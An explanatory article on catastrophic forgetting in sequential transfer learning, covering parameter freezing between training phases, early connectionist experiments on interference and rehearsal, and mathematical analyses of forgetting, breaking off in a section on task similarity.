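# Catastrophic forgetting in sequential transfer learning and the freezing of parameters between training phases

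## Parent task, child task, fine-tuning and freezing

Catastrophic forgetting is a large, fast loss of a learned skill when a neural network trains on something else. It is always a risk in sequential transfer learning, where a network trains on one task with plenty of data and then on a second task, often with little. One common response is freezing, which means holding some of the network's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) fixed during the second phase. Some people freeze parameters to keep the first skill. Others no longer need that skill, and freeze parameters because a network with few examples to learn from tends to overfit, meaning that it fits those examples well but does worse on new examples of the same task.

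Zoph, Yuret and colleagues (2016), in *Transfer Learning for Low-Resource Neural Machine Translation*, wanted a network that could translate Uzbek into English, but their Uzbek-English corpus held only 1.8 million English words, perhaps 100,000 sentences. (Ranathunga, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Machine Translation for Low-Resource Languages*, found that recent researchers tend to call a language pair low-resource below about half a million sentence pairs, and extremely low-resource below 100,000.) Zoph and colleagues therefore trained a French-English network first, on 300 million English words, and used its parameters as the starting point for Uzbek. During the Uzbek training they held the vectors for English words fixed, since English is the output language in both tasks. The resulting network had a BLEU score (explained below) of 14.4 on Uzbek test sentences, against 10.7 for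 a network that started from random parameters.

Here, French-English is the parent task, and the network trained on it is the parent model. Uzbek-English is the child task, and the retrained network is the child model. Much of the transfer learning literature uses "source task" and "target task" instead, but Kocmi and colleagues (2022) avoid those terms in *The Reality of Multi-Lingual Machine Translation* because a translation already has a source language and a target language.

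### The two training phases

A neural network is a calculation with adjustable numbers, called parameters. *A Gentle Introduction to torch.autograd* (2017), a tutorial for the widely used PyTorch software library, divides training into a forward pass and a backward pass. In the forward pass, the network turns an input into a prediction. The loss is a single number that measures how far the prediction is from the right answer. The backward pass computes each parameter's gradient, which is the rate at which the loss would change if that parameter increased slightly. Gradient descent then adjusts each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Training repeats these steps many thousands of times.

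For translation, the usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct translation, summed over all sentence pairs. A correct word adds 0.69 to the loss if the network gave it a probability of 0.5, and 4.6 if the probability was 0.01.

Stap (2025), in *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation*, writes the two phases as follows, with θ for all the parameters together, L for the loss, and D_p and D_c for the parent and child data:

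Phase 1: θ_p = argmin L(θ, D_p)

Phase 2: θ_c = argmin L(θ, D_c), starting from θ = θ_p

"Argmin" means the parameter values that minimize the loss. The second phase is fine-tuning, which continues training an already trained network on new data. Full fine-tuning updates every parameter.

The parent data D_p does not appear in the second line. French influences the second phase only through the starting values, so ruining French translation adds nothing to the loss. The starting values still matter a great deal, because a large network has many parameter settings that fit a small corpus about equally well, and the starting point strongly influences which one training reaches.

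### Freezing as a mask on the update

One step of gradient descent with freezing is, for each parameter i:

new θ_i = θ_i − η · m_i · g_i

Here g_i is the gradient, η is the learning rate, which scales the step, and m_i is the mask. A parameter with m_i = 1 trains normally, while one with m_i = 0 keeps its parent value because its update is zero. Suppose two parameters start at 0.50 and −0.20, their gradients are 2 and −1, and the learning rate is 0.1. Full fine-tuning, with a mask of (1, 1), moves them to 0.30 and −0.10. A mask of (0, 1) freezes the first parameter, so they become 0.50 and −0.10. Fine-tuning and freezing are therefore the same procedure with different masks, and a mask of all zeros returns the parent model.

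The same mask can serve different aims. In *Shapley Neuron Values for Continual Learning*, Vahedifar, Ray and Zhang (2026) aim to prevent forgetting, so they set the mask to 0 for the parts of an image network that contribute most to earlier tasks and leave the rest free to learn new ones. *GEM* (2025) uses the same update rule to adapt a model efficiently and effectively to a new task, so it picks out the parameters worth tuning and freezes the rest. Because the formula is the same in both cases, anyone reading a freezing experiment has to check which aim the experimenters had.

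A frozen parameter is still used in the forward pass, and in the backward pass the gradients for trainable parameters nearer the input still pass through it. Freezing some parameters therefore does not by itself keep the network's output fixed. If the layers around a frozen layer change, the output for a French sentence can change too.

The PyTorch tutorial shows a common extreme case of freezing. It starts with an image classifier of roughly 11 million parameters, freezes all of them, and replaces the last layer with a new one for ten labels. Training then changes only the new layer's 5,130 parameters.

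*Does optimizer skip update of parameters with requires_grad=False?*, a thread on PyTorch's discussion forum, includes an example in which a parameter marked as frozen may still change. The optimizer, which applies the updates, skips a parameter only if it has no stored gradient, and a gradient of zero counts as stored. Some optimizers add an average of past gradients to each update, so they can change a parameter even when its current gradient is zero. A mask used to freeze a layer therefore has to cover the whole update, including the part that comes from past gradients.

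### The parts of a translation network

Freezing experiments usually switch whole blocks of parameters on or off together. Zoph and colleagues divided their network into six:

| Block | What it does | In the French-to-Uzbek case |
|---|---|---|
| Source embeddings | Table with one vector per source-language word | Language changes |
| Encoder | Reads the source sentence, starting from those vectors | Language changes |
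| Decoder | Writes the translation one word at a time | English both times |
| Attention | Lets the decoder draw on the relevant source words at each step | Links the two languages |
| Target input embeddings | Vectors for the English words written so far | English both times |
| Target output embeddings (output layer) | Turns the decoder's state into a probability for every English word | English both times |

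They expected the source-language blocks to change more than the target-language ones, and in their main experiments froze only the two English embedding tables. They initialized each Uzbek word's vector with that of a randomly chosen French word, then updated it during training.

Their encoder and decoder were recurrent networks, which process a sentence word by word. The transformer, a 2017 design that relies on attention throughout, has since replaced recurrent networks almost everywhere, and its parts are not always as distinct. In the transformer that Kocmi and colleagues studied, the encoder and decoder share one embedding table, so freezing the embeddings fixes the vectors of both languages. Most large language models have only a decoder, so there is no separate encoder to freeze.

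### BLEU and perplexity

BLEU scores a translation from 0 to 100 by counting the word sequences that it shares with a human translation. Let p1 be the share of the output's single words that also occur in the human version, p2 the share of its two-word sequences, and likewise p3 and p4. Then

BLEU = 100 · BP · (p1 · p2 · p3 · p4)^(1/4)

where BP, the brevity penalty, falls below 1 when the output is shorter than the human translation. A sequence earns credit at most as often as it occurs in the human version, so repeating a safe word gains nothing. If the human translation is "she sold the old house last year" and the network produces "she sold the old house this year", the four shares are 6/7, 4/6, 3/5 and 2/4, the brevity penalty is 1, and the score is about 64. In practice the counts run over a whole test set. One wrong word in seven costs 36 points, which gives some idea of how rough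 a translation at 14 is.

Kocmi and colleagues point out that BLEU scores are not comparable across languages or test sets, so the French parent's 26 cannot be compared with the Uzbek child's 14.4. Only score differences on the same test set are meaningful. Stap adds that BLEU agrees less well with human judgment when translations are already good, but remains reliable for detecting poor output and large improvements. Low-resource translation mostly involves these two cases, so BLEU is still useful there.

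Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better. It is the exponential of the average loss per word. A model that always gave the correct next word a probability of one tenth would have a perplexity of 10. The Uzbek network without a parent had a perplexity of 22.4, meaning it was about as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among 22 words. Perplexity and BLEU can rank models differently because perplexity tests the model on each next word with the correct previous words supplied, whereas BLEU tests sentences the model has built from its own previous words, which may be wrong.

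### Losing the parent skill and overfitting the child data

To find out whether a network has lost its parent skill, one needs parent test data, in this case French sentences, and a score from before and after the child training. Continual learning, the field that studies networks learning a series of tasks, has a standard measure for this called backward transfer. Adel (2025), in *The Bayesian Approach to Continual Learning*, defines it as the accuracy on an earlier task at the end of all training, minus the accuracy on that task just after the network learned it, averaged over the earlier tasks. With one parent and one child the average disappears:

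backward transfer = parent accuracy after child training − parent accuracy before it

A network that falls from 90% to 35% on the parent task has a backward transfer of −55 points. A positive value would mean that child training had improved performance on the parent task.

To detect overfitting in the child model, one compares its score on its own training data with its score on a development set, a batch of child examples kept out of training and used to check progress. The French parent data doesn't help with this. Zoph and colleagues made the comparison for Uzbek. Networks with and without the French start ended at similar perplexities on the training data, but the one with the French start was much better on the development set, so they concluded that transfer had solved an overfitting problem. The gap between the two scores has to be read together with the development score itself,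 because a network that has learned nothing does equally badly on both sets.

Forgetting and overfitting can each occur without the other. A French network retrained on hundreds of millions of words of Uzbek might lose its French completely but hardly overfit. In the image example above, only a new last layer trains, so putting the old one back restores the parent model exactly, but the 5,130 new parameters could still overfit a set of fifty photographs. The freezing in the Uzbek experiment could not have been meant to preserve French, because the French word vectors had been reassigned to Uzbek words and the encoder was free to change. The English vectors were kept fixed to help with Uzbek.

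Losing the parent task often doesn't matter, because anyone who saves a copy of the model's parameters before fine-tuning can load the copy when they need that task again. Kocmi and colleagues accordingly treat this loss as acceptable in transfer learning, and Adel notes that the field evaluates models only on the new task.

Keeping a separate model file for each task is not a solution when one model must serve both. Stap observes that with one model per language pair, the number of models grows with the square of the number of languages. Choosing a file also requires knowing which task an input belongs to. Adel gives the example of a network that learns to tell handwritten 1s from 2s, and later 7s from 8s. If a digit then arrives with no indication of its group, the network has to tell a 1 from a 7, which the two separate models cannot do. *Residual Continual Learning* (2020) describes forgetting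 as a serious problem exactly when both tasks demand high performance, and joint training on both datasets as the better solution when the old data are still available.

Forgetting in large language models affects the most people, because users expect one model to do everything. Stap fine-tuned models of 7 to 65 billion parameters on translated text. General translation quality rose, but most of the models' other useful abilities declined, including control over the formality of a translation and the translation of whole documents. The decline began with as few as 18,000 training examples. Users still need the parent skills, and a saved copy of the original model does not give them those skills and the better translations in one model.

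### Kinds of evidence

Researchers have studied forgetting and freezing in several ways. The oldest is simulation with very small networks, beginning with McCloskey and Cohen's demonstration of forgetting in 1989. These simulations take little compute and are easy to control, but their results may not hold for large networks. Mathematical analysis can prove why an update for one task disturbs another, or why fewer free parameters mean less overfitting, but only under assumptions that real networks partly satisfy. Tracking the parent score during fine-tuning shows how quickly and how far it falls in networks people actually use. It cannot distinguish knowledge that training has erased from knowledge that is still in the parameters but no longer reaches the output, so other researchers examine what has changed inside the network. Controlled freezing experiments come closest to testing cause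 and effect, because researchers train the same child task under different masks and compare the scores. The results hold for particular pairs of tasks and amounts of data, and a better score under one mask does not by itself explain why that mask was better.

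## Experiments with small networks, 1989 to 1999

Psychologists were the first to treat catastrophic forgetting as a serious problem, because they wanted to use neural networks as models of human memory. In the 1980s many of them worked with connectionist networks, which were small forerunners of today's networks and stored everything they learned in one shared set of weights. They usually trained such a network on all its examples at once, in random order. Researchers knew that new learning could disturb old learning, but tended to describe the effect as mild or easy to avoid. In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen tested that view by teaching a network one topic at a time.

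### Learning the ones, then the twos

McCloskey and Cohen taught their network simple addition. It had 28 input units, 50 hidden units, 24 output units and about 2,600 connections. Twelve input units represented each of the two digits in a sum, and the remaining four represented the operation. Each digit switched on three neighbouring units, shifted one place along from those of the digit below it, so 1 and 2 had two units in common.

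McCloskey and Cohen first trained the network on 17 "ones" facts, 1 + 1 through 9 + 1 and 1 + 2 through 1 + 9. Once it had all of them right, they trained it only on the 17 "twos" facts and kept testing it on the ones. Accuracy on the ones fell from 100% to 57% after one pass through the twos, 30% after two, 20% after five, 1% after ten, and 0% by the fifteenth. Performance got worse early in the second phase even on 1 + 2 and 2 + 1, which belong to both sets.

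Hetherington and Seidenberg (1989), in *Is There "Catastropic Interference" in Connectionist Networks?*, rebuilt the network and got similar results. They dropped 2 + 1 from the ones addition problems and 1 + 2 from the twos, which left 16 problems in each set and no overlap. Averaged over five runs, the number of correct answers on the ones fell from 16 to 8.6 after one pass through the twos and to 2.8 after five.

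Limited capacity can't explain the forgetting, because the same network learned all the sums when McCloskey and Cohen mixed them together. The forgetting is better explained by the overlap between inputs. The sums 1 + 5 and 2 + 5 each activate seven input units and share six of them, but they need different answers. Training the network to answer 7 for the second sum also pushes it towards 7 for the first, and the first sum no longer appears in training to correct this.

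### Comparing the network with people

People also forget, so the psychologists needed human results to compare with the networks'. In 1959 Barnes and Underwood had asked volunteers to learn pairs of nonsense syllables and adjectives, such as "dax" with "regal", and then a second list that paired the same syllables with new adjectives. The volunteers' recall of the first list declined gradually as they practiced the second.

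McCloskey and Cohen gave a network the equivalent task, with a context pattern added to each input to mark its list. The network learned every pair when training mixed the two lists. When the lists came one after the other, it forgot almost all of the first list after an amount of practice on the second that had left people remembering about half. Its wrong answers tended to resemble the second list's adjectives. The effect is easy to reproduce. In a teaching simulation on pkg.go.dev, a documentation site for Go code, the error on the first list falls during training and then jumps back up when the second list begins.

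They then tried to get rid of the interference. They changed the number of hidden units and the learning rate, trained the network on the first list well past mastery, gave the output units different target values, and froze some of the connections. None of these changes reduced the interference to an acceptable level.

One of the earliest attempts to protect an old skill by freezing some of a network's connections failed. The old answers probably also depended on the unfrozen connections, which kept changing during training on the second list.

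### Recognition memory

Ratcliff (1990), in *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, found similar forgetting in a different memory test. In a recognition test, people study items one after another and later judge whether a given item was among them. Ratcliff used encoder networks, which learn to reproduce their input at their output. If the output is close to the input, the network counts as having recognized the item.

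The network quickly forgot well-learned items as it learned new ones. One training pass on new material caused a significant loss, and the output for an old item was often a blend of old and new items. Items learned as a group were retained better than items learned singly, but the loss was still severe. Adding hidden units did not reduce the forgetting.

The second problem Ratcliff identified was that networks often became worse at telling studied items from unstudied ones as they studied more, whereas people become better. In 1995, Noel and Amanda Sharkey offered an explanation they called catastrophic remembering. A network that has learned to copy enough items can end up copying anything, including items it has never seen, so copying an item accurately is no longer evidence that the network has studied it. Reducing forgetting can cause this problem, because the usual remedy is to train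 on a large and varied set of examples.

### Overlap in the hidden layer

French (1991), in *Using Semi-Distributed Representations to Overcome Catastrophic Forgetting in Connectionist Networks*, blamed the forgetting on overlap. A network represents each input as a pattern of activity across its hidden units, and two inputs that use the same hidden units also use the same weights. French measured the overlap between two patterns by taking the smaller of the two activities at each hidden unit and averaging. For the patterns (0.2, 0.1, 0.9, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.0, 1.0, 0.2), that gives

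(0.2 + 0.0 + 0.9 + 0.1) / 4 = 0.3

Overlap matters because the training rule changes the weight between a hidden unit and an output unit in proportion to the hidden unit's activity. If a unit is almost inactive for a new item, its outgoing weights hardly change, so old items that rely on that unit are little affected. Damage occurs where a unit is active for both old and new items.

French therefore tried to make the patterns sparser with a method called activation sharpening. On each training step, it slightly raises the activity of the few most active hidden units, from A to A + α(1 − A), and lowers that of all the others, from A to A − αA. With α at 0.2, a strong unit at 0.6 rises to 0.68 and a weaker one at 0.3 falls to 0.24. The method then adjusts the weights from the input layer so that the network will produce the sharper pattern next time, and ordinary training continues.

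The test used a network with eight units in each of its three layers. French trained it on eleven associations, added one new association, and counted how many training cycles the network needed to relearn one of the original eleven.

| Hidden units sharpened | Average cycles to relearn |
|---|---|
| 0 (standard training) | 330 |
| 1 | 81 |
| 2 | 53 |
| 3 | 175 |
| 4 | 326 |
| 5 | 346 |

French suggested sharpening just enough units to give every item its own combination. Eight hidden units allow 8 patterns with one strong unit and 28 with two, so the rule gives two for eleven associations. Sharpening two units also gave the best result in the table. The results are averages over twenty runs, and French stopped any run that reached 500 cycles, so the slowest runs may have needed more cycles than were recorded.

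French expected sparse patterns to weaken generalization, the ability to handle inputs a network has never seen. A network generalizes because similar inputs share hidden units, and sparse patterns reduce that sharing. French had not yet measured the loss in 1991. Two years later, in the workshop report *Catastrophic interference in connectionist networks*, French acknowledged the more basic problem that sharpening did not work on large data sets because there were too few sparse patterns for all the data. At the same workshop, Stephan Lewandowsky disputed the loss of generalization. In Lewandowsky's simulations, sharpening reduced interference without harming generalization, while methods that narrowed the range of inputs each hidden unit responded to did harm it.

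### The stability-plasticity dilemma

Both sides of that dispute were working on an older problem, the stability-plasticity dilemma. A memory has to be plastic enough to take in new information and stable enough to keep what it has. In *Pseudo-recurrent connectionist networks* (1997), French put a lookup table at the stable end of the scale and a standard network at the plastic end. A lookup table stores each item in its own slot, so adding one disturbs nothing, but it can't respond to an input it has no entry for. A standard network often can, but the property that lets it do so also makes it lose old knowledge when it learns something new.

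Freezing is a crude way to balance stability and plasticity, because a frozen weight is perfectly stable and has no plasticity. Researchers freeze weights for stability when they want to keep the parent skill, and for lower plasticity when they want to prevent overfitting.

### How much the network had really lost

Hetherington and Seidenberg doubted that the network had lost the ones addition facts. They borrowed a test from the nineteenth-century psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus, who measured memory by savings, or how much faster a person relearns something than they first learned it. A network that has lost a skill entirely should take as long to relearn it as to learn something new of equal difficulty.

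They trained their network on the ones for 40 passes, then on the twos for 40, and then on a mixture of the ones and the threes, which were new to it. Over the first 25 passes of this last phase, the ones improved significantly faster than the threes. A control network that learned both sets from the beginning learned them equally easily, so the faster improvement on the ones must have come from the earlier training.

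In the experiment's best-known result, correct answers on the ones rose from 12.5% to 86.3% in three passes and reached 97.5% after five, but the threes improved about as fast over those five passes. Most of the rapid recovery must therefore have come from something that helped with any sum. Only the difference that emerged more slowly between the two sets is evidence that the network remembered the ones in particular.

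Hetherington and Seidenberg also looked at a larger network, which had learned to pronounce 2,897 one-syllable English words. Twenty training trials on "pint" made its pronunciation of "tint" worse. Two trials on "tint" then reduced the error on that word to below its level before the "pint" trials.

Savings soon became a standard measure. All three speakers at the 1993 workshop used it, and *Reducing retroactive interference in connectionist models of recognition memory* (Tetewsky, Shultz and Buckingham, 1993) applied a relearning measure to an expanded version of Ratcliff's task. Later work found that some forgetting leaves little or no advantage in relearning. A score of zero on the old task doesn't show which kind of forgetting has occurred. The same uncertainty now arises with large models, where some apparently lost skills come back after very little training.

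### Changing the training instead of the network

Other replies blamed the training method. Kortge argued in *Episodic Memory in Connectionist Networks* (1990) that the standard training rule, not the architecture, caused the interference. Kortge's alternative rule concentrated the weight changes on the parts of an input that the network had failed to reproduce and left the familiar parts alone. It reduced forgetting considerably but worked only for networks trained to reproduce their input, which rules out tasks like addition and translation.

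Hetherington and Seidenberg objected to teaching all the ones problems and then dropping them for good, because arithmetic textbooks are not organized that way. They instead introduced new sets of problems gradually and phased out old sets over several stages. After 35 passes without a ones problem, during which it trained on 2,730 other problems, the network still answered 91% of the ones correctly. The network and the task were almost the same as before, and the main change was the order of the examples.

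The reply most relevant to transfer learning came from McRae and Hetherington in 1993. They pointed out that people rarely start a new task without prior knowledge, whereas the networks in these experiments began with random weights. When they first trained a network on a random sample of items from a highly regular domain, such as the spelling and sound of English words, catastrophic interference virtually disappeared during the sequential learning that followed.

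Hetherington explained at the 1993 workshop that the earlier training gave new items hidden patterns that overlapped less than they would have in an untrained network. In a regular domain, a new item also mostly agrees with what the network already does, so learning it requires only small changes.

This finding depends on the new items following the old rules, so it doesn't show that pretrained networks are safe from forgetting in general. When a French-English translation network starts learning Uzbek, the new source words don't follow the regularities it learned from French.

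### Rehearsal and pseudorehearsal

The simplest remedy was to keep some old items in the training mix. Researchers called this rehearsal, and it is now often called replay in machine learning. They tried many ways of choosing which old items to keep, and all of them reduced forgetting. Rehearsal puts some of the parent data back in the loss, so the weights have to fit both old and new examples.

Rehearsal requires someone to have kept the old examples. Anthony Robins showed in 1995 that a network can make rough substitutes for them, a technique known as pseudorehearsal:

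1. Train the network on the old items, as usual.
2. Before any new training, feed it random inputs and record what it outputs for each one.
3. Treat each random input and its recorded output as a training example, or pseudopattern.
4. Mix the pseudopatterns with the new items and train on both.

In the addition network, a pseudopattern would be a random string of 28 numbers, which probably corresponds to no sum, paired with the 24 numbers the network outputs in response. The output can be meaningless, but it records how the network behaved for that input, and enough such pairs approximate the whole function the network had learned. Training the network to reproduce them roughly preserves that function, including its answers to the real old items. Robins's pseudopatterns reduced forgetting significantly, although real old items worked better.

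Pseudorehearsal lets every weight change but penalizes changes in the network's behaviour, unlike freezing, which fixes the weights in the hope that the behaviour will stay the same.

### Two memories

McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly (1995), in *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex*, argued that the brain avoids catastrophic forgetting by using two learning systems. The hippocampus stores new experiences quickly, while the neocortex learns slowly. The hippocampus trains the neocortex by repeatedly reactivating recent memories, mixed in with other experiences.

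Some of the evidence came from people with brain damage. People who lose the hippocampus on both sides struggle to form new memories and lose recent ones, but keep memories from long ago. In some severe cases, the lost period reaches back 15 years or more. Animal experiments found the same pattern over days or weeks. Rats that had hippocampal surgery within a day of an experience performed at chance when tested on it, while rats that had the surgery later did much better, as if the memory had come to depend less on the hippocampus.

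The other part came from a network simulation by David Rumelhart, which McClelland and colleagues repeated. The network learned facts about plants and animals, for example that a robin can grow, move and fly. They used small weight changes and mixed all the facts together through 500 passes. Changes that served only one fact tended to cancel out, while changes that served many facts built up. The network came to give similar concepts similar internal patterns, although the training did not specify which concepts were alike. Fast learning of one fact at a time would spoil this structure, so they argued that the brain needs a separate system for fast learning.

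French thought the theory left a gap. New information can still erase old information, however slowly the hippocampus passes it on, unless the old items are mixed back in, and people do not reliably encounter those items again. French's example was someone who vividly remembers a grandfather's kitchen table after twenty years without seeing it and after seeing thousands of other tables.

French built a network in two halves, one to store old knowledge and one to learn new items. The storage half receives random inputs and produces pseudopatterns, which the learning half learns alongside each new item. The learning half's weights then replace those of the storage half, and training on the next item can begin. Because the storage half stays fixed during each round, it is in effect a frozen copy of the parent model, used as a teacher. This network forgot gradually, whereas a standard one forgot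 catastrophically.

People differ from networks less sharply than this debate sometimes suggested. In *Catastrophic Interference in Human Motor Learning*, people adapting their movements showed signs of catastrophic interference under some conditions and seemed immune under others. Rats can resemble networks even more closely. In experiments from the 1990s, rats learned to expect food after 40 seconds and then after 8. When the interval went back to 40 seconds, they relearned it no faster than they had learned the 8-second interval. Rats that had learned both intervals together switched between them quickly.

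### From a few dozen items to large pretrained networks

The cause that these experiments identified also applies to modern networks. Fine-tuning a large model is the same procedure as training a small network on the ones addition facts and then on the twos, and the shared weights change to fit only the new examples. According to *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024), deep networks that rival human intelligence in other ways still almost completely lack the ability to learn continually. The effect has persisted through more than thirty years of larger networks and new architectures, so it was not specific to the 2,600-connection network that learned addition.

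The size and speed of forgetting in these simulations do not carry over to parent models. McCloskey and Cohen's network started from random weights and knew 17 facts, whereas a parent model starts the second phase with much more structured knowledge. McRae and Hetherington's result suggests that such a model should forget less, and that the early simulations exaggerate the loss. Yet models of up to 65 billion parameters still lost other abilities when Stap fine-tuned them on translations. Pretraining on structured data may reduce forgetting without eliminating it, especially when the new examples train one narrow kind of response.

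The training settings also matter. McCloskey and Cohen used a learning rate of 0.25, about seven times what one handbook of the period recommended for a network of that shape. The other rates they tried did not prevent the forgetting, so the high rate does not explain it away, but it is a reason not to expect a fall to 57% after one pass in other experiments.

Hetherington and Seidenberg got opposite results from nearly the same network by changing the training schedule. They pointed out that each simulation, including their own, tests only one of a huge number of possible combinations of network and schedule, and they doubted that anyone could find general principles by studying toy problems.

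These experiments also provide almost no evidence about overfitting. McCloskey and Cohen tested their network only on the addition facts it had trained on, so their results don't show whether it had learned addition or memorized the answers. Their failed attempt at freezing is therefore evidence only about whether freezing prevents forgetting, and even that evidence is weak. A network with one hidden layer has just two sets of connections, and every item uses both. Freezing may work better in a large network with many layers if the old and new tasks depend on different layers.

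## Mathematical analysis of why new training overwrites old solutions

A short calculation offers an alternative to the toy simulations that Hetherington and Seidenberg distrusted. It approximates how much new training damages the parent skill in any network whose loss changes smoothly, whatever the network's task.

### The second-order formula

Suppose parent training ends at parameters θ, and child training then moves them by Δθ. If L_P is the parent loss and the move is small, the standard approximation for a smooth function (a second-order Taylor expansion) is

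L_P(θ + Δθ) − L_P(θ) ≈ ∇L_P · Δθ + ½ Δθᵀ H_P Δθ

The left side is the forgetting, measured as a rise in the parent loss. In the first term on the right, ∇L_P lists the parent loss's gradients, one per parameter. The dot product multiplies each gradient by the change in its parameter and adds up the results. The second term measures how sharply the parent loss curves along the line of the move. It uses the Hessian H_P, a table of how fast each gradient changes as each parameter changes.

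Parent training lowers the loss until the gradients are close to zero, so the first term nearly vanishes. *Understanding the Role of Training Regimes in Continual Learning* (Mirzadeh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2020) and *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (Watts, Li and colleagues, 2026) both drop it for this reason. The damage then grows with the square of the length of the move and with the curvature of the parent loss in that direction. A short move in a sharply curved direction can therefore ruin the parent skill, even though a long move in a flat direction barely affects it.

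Mirzadeh and colleagues also derived an upper bound on the increase in parent loss, ½ λ ‖Δθ‖², where λ is the largest curvature of that loss in any direction and ‖Δθ‖ is the length of the parameter change. If λ is 10 and the change has length 0.1, the parent loss rises by at most 0.05.

Ordinary child training does nothing to avoid the parent's sensitive directions. Some methods for preserving the parent skill, such as elastic weight consolidation, add a penalty based on this formula to the child loss.

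The formula holds only near θ, and Mirzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that it can be arbitrarily inaccurate when the parameters of a nonlinear network move far from θ. The first term also matters if parent training stopped early. In that case, a child update can lower the parent loss if it continues in the direction parent training was taking.

### A network with two weights

A simple example is a network with two weights, w1 and w2, whose output is w1·x1 + w2·x2. The parent task has a single training example, the input (1, 1) with target 2. Gradient descent from zero changes both weights equally and ends at w1 = w2 = 1.

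The child task also has one example, the input (1, 0) with target 3. The parent model outputs 1 for it. Each weight's gradient is the error times that weight's input, so training changes w1 but not w2, whose input is 0. Training ends with the weights at (3, 1). The model now gets the child example right, but its output for the parent example has risen from 2 to 4.

The formula gives the same result. If the loss is half the squared error, H_P is a two-by-two matrix of ones. The move is (2, 0), so the second term is ½ · 2 · 2 = 2, which is half the square of the new parent error. The match is exact because the squared error of a linear model is a quadratic function of its weights.

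The weights (3, −1) satisfy both tasks, so capacity is not the problem. Child training doesn't reach these weights because the child example's gradient with respect to w2 is zero.

The parent output depends only on the sum of the two weights, so moving them along (1, 1) changes the parent loss, while moving them along (1, −1) does not. If the child input had been (1, −1), again with target 3, gradient descent would have moved the weights to (2.5, −0.5), and the parent output would still be 2. This move is slightly longer than the harmful one (2.1 against 2) but does not harm parent performance. French's overlap account applies the same idea to patterns of hidden units.

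Going back and forth between the first two tasks gradually repairs the damage:

| Training phase | Weights afterwards | Parent output (target 2) | Child output (target 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent | (1, 1) | 2 | 1 |
| Child | (3, 1) | 4 | 3 |
| Parent | (2, 0) | 2 | 2 |
| Child | (3, 0) | 3 | 3 |
| Parent | (2.5, −0.5) | 2 | 2.5 |
| Child | (3, −0.5) | 2.5 | 3 |

The parent error measured after each child phase halves each time, from 2 to 1 to 0.5. The weights approach (3, −1), the same solution that rehearsal would reach.

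Freezing either weight works badly here. If we freeze w1, the parent output stays at 2, but the child output stays at 1 because w2 does not affect it. If we freeze w2, the parent skill is still lost, because child training would not have changed w2. The two weights are equally important to the parent individually, and a mask acts on individual weights, but the sensitive direction is a combination of both.

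A child update restricted to the flat direction (1, −1) would have gone straight to (3, −1). Gradient projection methods apply this principle by removing from each update the part that would disturb earlier tasks. Freezing whole layers of a large network could approximate this only if the sensitive directions lie mostly within those layers.

### Sequential linear regression as repeated projection

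Evron, Moroshko and colleagues (2022) developed the general theory of this example in *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?* They considered linear models with more weights than any task has independent examples, so every task has infinitely many exact solutions. They trained on one task at a time until its loss reached zero, with no protection for earlier tasks.

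Under these conditions gradient descent ends at the solution nearest to its starting point, so learning a task projects the current weights perpendicularly onto the set of that task's solutions. In the example, the parent's solutions form the line w1 + w2 = 2 and the child's form the line w1 = 3. The alternating training above zigzags between the two lines towards their intersection at (3, −1). Mathematicians had already studied such alternating projections as a way of solving equations.

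The central assumption is that some set of weights solves all the tasks at once. Under this assumption, no projection can move the weights farther from that joint solution, but forgetting still happens. In the example, training on the child task reduced the distance to the joint solution, (3, −1), from 2.8 to 2, while the error on the parent task rose from 0 to 2.

Evron and colleagues found that training on two tasks in sequence avoids forgetting, whatever the targets are, exactly when every principal angle between the tasks is 0° or 90°. Principal angles describe how two sets of input directions lie relative to each other. When each task has one example, the only principal angle is the angle between the two inputs, which is 45° for (1, 1) and (1, 0) and 90° for (1, 1) and (1, −1). An angle of 0° avoids forgetting only because the analysis assumes that a joint solution exists. If two tasks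 require different answers to the same input, no weights can satisfy both, and the model ends up fitting the task trained last.

If a single angle θ separates the parent and child tasks, and training alternates between them for k phases, ending on the child, the largest possible parent loss is (cos²θ)^(k−1) · (1 − cos²θ). The loss is the squared error, with the inputs and the joint solution scaled to have size at most 1.

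| Angle between tasks | After one parent and one child phase | After five of each |
|---|---|---|
| 10° | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| 20° | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 45° | 0.25 | 0.001 |
| 70° | 0.10 | almost 0 |
| 90° | 0 | 0 |

After one pass through the tasks, forgetting is greatest when the tasks are at 45° to each other. After several passes, it is greatest when they are nearly identical, because each projection between two almost parallel lines makes little progress toward their intersection.

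Evron and colleagues also proved that forgetting can be almost total when a long series of tasks appears once each, in an order chosen to cause it. Repeating the tasks in a cycle or in random order prevents this, and the loss on earlier tasks shrinks towards zero with further training. *From Continual Learning to SGD and Back* (Evron et al., 2025) proves that random order is enough even without repetition, provided the series is long. Its upper bound on forgetting that does not depend on the number of weights shrinks slowly, as one over the fourth root of the number of tasks. Ignoring constants, the bound falls to 0.1 only after 10,000 tasks.

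*Optimal Rates in Continual Linear Regression via Increasing Regularization* (2025) gives a faster method for random task orders. The method increasingly penalizes movement away from earlier weights and achieves the best possible rate, one over the number of tasks. In experiments in *Are Greedy Task Orderings Better Than Random in Continual Linear Regression?* (2025), putting dissimilar tasks next to each other was faster than random order, but the paper also includes a proof that a single pass in such an order can cause catastrophic forgetting.

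Ordinary transfer learning has one parent phase and one child phase, so these guarantees for long series of tasks don't cover it. The two-task result applies to the extent that the linear model does.

The linear model approximates a neural network well only in the neural tangent kernel regime, where an extremely wide network learns while its weights hardly move. The network's hidden features then barely change, and its output is nearly linear in the weights. Fine-tuning that changes the features falls outside this regime, and the curvature of the parent loss can then change during fine-tuning. Practitioners also often stop fine-tuning long before the loss reaches zero. A joint solution that fits both parent and child data is plausible for a very large network, but not when the two datasets require different responses to the same prompt.

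### How similar the tasks are

Experiments with image classifiers had found that networks forget most when the old and new tasks are moderately similar, rather than when they are least similar. Lee, Goldt and Saxe (2021) looked for a theoretical explanation in *Continual Learning in the Teacher-Student Setup*. They trained a small "student" network to copy the outputs of a fixed "teacher" network, then switched it to a second teacher. They controlled how similar the tasks were by varying the overlap between the two teachers' input weights, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical.

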